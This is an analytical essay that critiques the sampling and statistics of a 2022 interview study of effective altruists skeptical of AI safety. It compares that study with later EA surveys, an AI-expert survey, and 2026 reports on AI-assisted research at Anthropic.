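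Thirteen headings in the post have a single entry and so rest on one person each, which is a hint that something is missing. When ecologists see many species only once, they take it as a sign that other species remain unseen. By the same reasoning, a 23rd interviewee would have had a fair chance of adding a heading. That chance is hard to estimate, because the number of single entries also depends on how finely Trötzmüller divided the material.

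The formula optimistically assumes that everyone who holds a view mentions it. If only half of them do, the chance that a view held by one skeptic in ten comes up in the 22 interviews falls from 90 to 68 per cent, because only one skeptic in twenty would mention it.

The calculation also assumes a random draw. For volunteers, *p* has to be the share who hold the view among people who would see the invitation and answer it, and nobody knows that share. An EA who doubts AI safety but hopes for a grant from people who fund it may keep quiet. If one skeptic in ten holds a view but only one in fifty of the likely volunteers does, the chance of hearing it drops to 36 per cent. On the other hand, people who enjoy arguing about machine learning are probably keener than most to answer, so 22 volunteers may reveal more of their arguments than 22 random skeptics would.

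None of this affects the objections Trötzmüller did find, because one interviewee is enough to show that a view exists among EAs. Listing a view also lets other people recognise it. A commenter called levin recognised "The A-Team is already working on this" and linked to that heading from an article urging more EAs to try technical AI safety research. In levin's experience, people who reject nearly every other objection in the post still stay out of the field because of this one, which levin considers mistaken. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the objection also matters among EAs who are not skeptics.

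### Why the shares are out of reach

Suppose Trötzmüller had drawn his 22 skeptics at random, and 11 of them had believed that people could always switch a dangerous AI off. His best estimate for all skeptics would be 50 per cent. The standard error would be the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 22, or about 10.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) of roughly 29 to 71 per cent. He could not have told whether a minority or a large majority of skeptics held the belief. He would have needed about 385 people to reduce the margin of error from 21 points to 5. One skeptic in eight could hold an objection that none of the 22 raised.

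More interviews would reduce sampling error but not selection bias. If half of all skeptics thought AGI was impossible, but were half as likely as other skeptics to volunteer because they found the subject pointless, they would make up only a third of the volunteers. With 22 volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval around that third would run from about 14 to 53 per cent, which includes the true figure of 50 per cent. With 2,200 volunteers, it would narrow to between 31 and 35 per cent and exclude the true figure.

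The interviews contain no information at all about how many EAs are skeptics, since Trötzmüller admitted nobody else.

### The missing comparison group

Trötzmüller suspected from the start that some skeptics had never come across the best replies to their arguments. Sixty per cent of his interviewees had spent at most 50 hours on AI safety, which seems to fit his suspicion, but he did not ask EAs who accept the case for AI safety how long they had spent on it, so there is no figure to compare this with. If 60 per cent of them had also spent at most 50 hours, there would be no sign that exposure makes any difference.

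Suppose instead that the figure for convinced EAs were 20 per cent. Doubt and inexperience would then go together, but we still wouldn't know which led to the other, since people who find an argument unconvincing tend to stop reading about it. To find out, someone would have to follow people over time, or give some of them more to read and see whether their views changed.

The figures do support the weaker conclusion that people can remain skeptical after a good deal of exposure, since eight or nine of the skeptics interviewed reported at least 100 hours of it.

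### What the readers wanted from the sample

Denise Melchin suggested that better-informed skeptics would have supplied better arguments, and she is probably right. Someone who wants the strongest case against AI safety should look for people who know the standard replies and still disagree, even if they are untypical. But Trötzmüller wanted to improve communication, so beginners belonged in his sample, just as someone writing an introductory course needs to hear from beginners too. Melchin's point matters most when people use the list in a debate. Good answers to all 37 headings would not refute skepticism, because a better-informed skeptic may have a reason that is not on the list.

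The commenter jacobpfau asked which arguments were most common and which were most often decisive. An argument can be common without being decisive. For example, nearly every skeptic might mention that earlier predictions about AI failed, even if hardly any would change their mind had the predictions come true. That argument would rank first in a count of mentions, but focusing on it would persuade few people.

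The same commenter's view that arguments common only among newcomers need little work seems doubtful. Introductory material is mostly for people with little experience, and the objections it can address are the ones that fade with reading. The sample was also too small to identify such arguments. Suppose that 6 of the 13 interviewees with at most 50 hours had raised an argument, but only 2 of the 9 with more had. If experience made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in four.

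Roddy MacSween proposed having both skeptical and worried EAs rank the arguments, which would supply the comparison group that the interviews lack. If both groups ranked the same objection first, it would probably be a serious one that worried EAs think other considerations outweigh. An objection that only the skeptics ranked highly would be more likely to be the source of the disagreement. Another commenter, Marcel D, wanted a wider study of which arguments persuade which audiences and how much weight people give to expert statements as opposed to theory.

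### The EA Surveys of 2022 and 2024

A much larger survey of the movement ran a few months after the post. Jamie E and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that about 3,000 respondents rated a range of causes in November and December 2022, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. Global poverty and AI risk were rated highest, closely followed by biosecurity. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk highest on average, while less engaged respondents rated it lower and rated global poverty and climate change higher than the highly engaged did.

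This makes it less surprising that Trötzmüller found so many skeptics who spent little time on EA. But he asked for hours per week, whereas survey respondents placed themselves on a scale from no engagement to high engagement, and about 55 per cent chose one of the top two levels. Someone who spends four hours a week on EA could reasonably choose "moderate" or "considerable", and only "considerable" would count as highly engaged. So we can't tell what share of the 22 would have counted as highly engaged.

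The survey also did not ask whether AI safety was overrated. The closest question, which asked how EA should divide its resources, was in a supplement that about 600 people took in December 2023 and January 2024, though not all of them answered every part. Respondents gave AI risk 23 per cent on average. As Jamie E and Moss point out, this was more than the movement spent on it by a 2019 estimate, but less than a group of EA leaders wanted in 2019. An EA could therefore want to raise spending on AI safety above its 2019 level and still think that the movement's leaders overrated it. Trötzmüller's second screening question did not specify whose rating he meant.

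The 2022 survey is more helpful on the ideas behind some of the objections. One of the 22 called the case for AI risk "Pascal's mugging", a term for arguments that demand a large sacrifice because of a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. In the survey, 66 per cent of respondents said they were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact, and 19 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed also tended to rate AI risk higher. This suggests that only a minority of the movement shares the discomfort behind the objection, though it doesn't show how many EAs would make the objection itself, since many people think the risk from AI is far from tiny.

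By the 2024 survey, AI risk had drawn level with global health and poverty as the top-rated cause. About 70 per cent of the roughly 1,850 people who answered rated it a top or near-top priority. The other 30 per cent were not all skeptics in Trötzmüller's sense, because the next rating down still meant that the cause deserved significant resources. The respondents to both surveys were also volunteers. There were enough of them to make the random error small, but they may still differ from the people who didn't answer.

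### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned interview material into a survey, though with AI experts instead of EAs. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and replies from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then reworded the top nine as statements for people to rate. About 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, received the survey by email, and 111 (roughly 10 per cent) responded.

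Four of the statements come close to headings in the 2022 list.

| Statement in Field's survey | Experts who agreed | Similar heading in the 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | The risk is too small |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Long timelines mean we should invest less |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | AGI will be used as a tool with human oversight |
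| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Just switch it off |

Yet 77 per cent also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated every statement, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These two views are consistent, and they resemble those of the interviewees who accepted that AI could cause extinction but thought EA overrated the problem.

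Field also measured how familiar people on both sides were with AI safety terms, which Trötzmüller did not. Experts who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship, and they were both familiar with the terms and very worried, so they may have produced part of the correlation. Their scores probably come from only seven people, since their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh.

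The survey also included an experiment. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but no text had a statistically significant effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what 50 hours might do, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one might have expected a larger effect.

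Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, that only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey, and that the list of objections was short because it included only the most popular ones. None of the nine statements covers other uses for charitable money or suspicion of the AI safety community, which take up much of the second half of Trötzmüller's list. The percentages also come from AI experts, who may reject the risk for different reasons than EAs do. A study of EAs could follow the same order, with open interviews to find the objections and then a survey to measure how many people agree with each.

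### Objections from the GPT-3 period

The interviewees gave their opinions before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Trötzmüller does not report interviewing them again. In the EA Surveys, the average rating of AI risk rose between 2022 and 2024, but different people answered each time, so the rise may have come from skeptics changing their minds or leaving the movement.

Some of the objections, such as doubts about trusting researchers who call their own field the most important one, have hardly aged because they do not depend on what the latest model can do. The objections about the pace and direction of AI research do depend on it, and events have since tested one of them. Under the heading "Recursive self-improvement seems implausible", an interviewee doubted that an AI slightly smarter than people would automatically improve itself until it was a billion times smarter, and added,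 "We have not seen any evidence of that." This person thought that AI gets better at the one thing people train it to do and does not then "take the reins" and improve itself at others. A second interviewee asked why anyone would give an AI access to its own code.

AI companies now do this routinely because it speeds up their work. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research, and about 30,000 AI agents were active on the main internal platform at any one time. None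 of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Two months later, the evaluation group METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks were analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

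The first interviewee's remark about evidence is out of date, because AI now does a substantial part of the work of improving AI. This doesn't settle the doubt about a sudden leap to vastly superhuman intelligence, since a doubling of the pace, with people still supervising the work, is much less than the automatic leap the interviewee had in mind.
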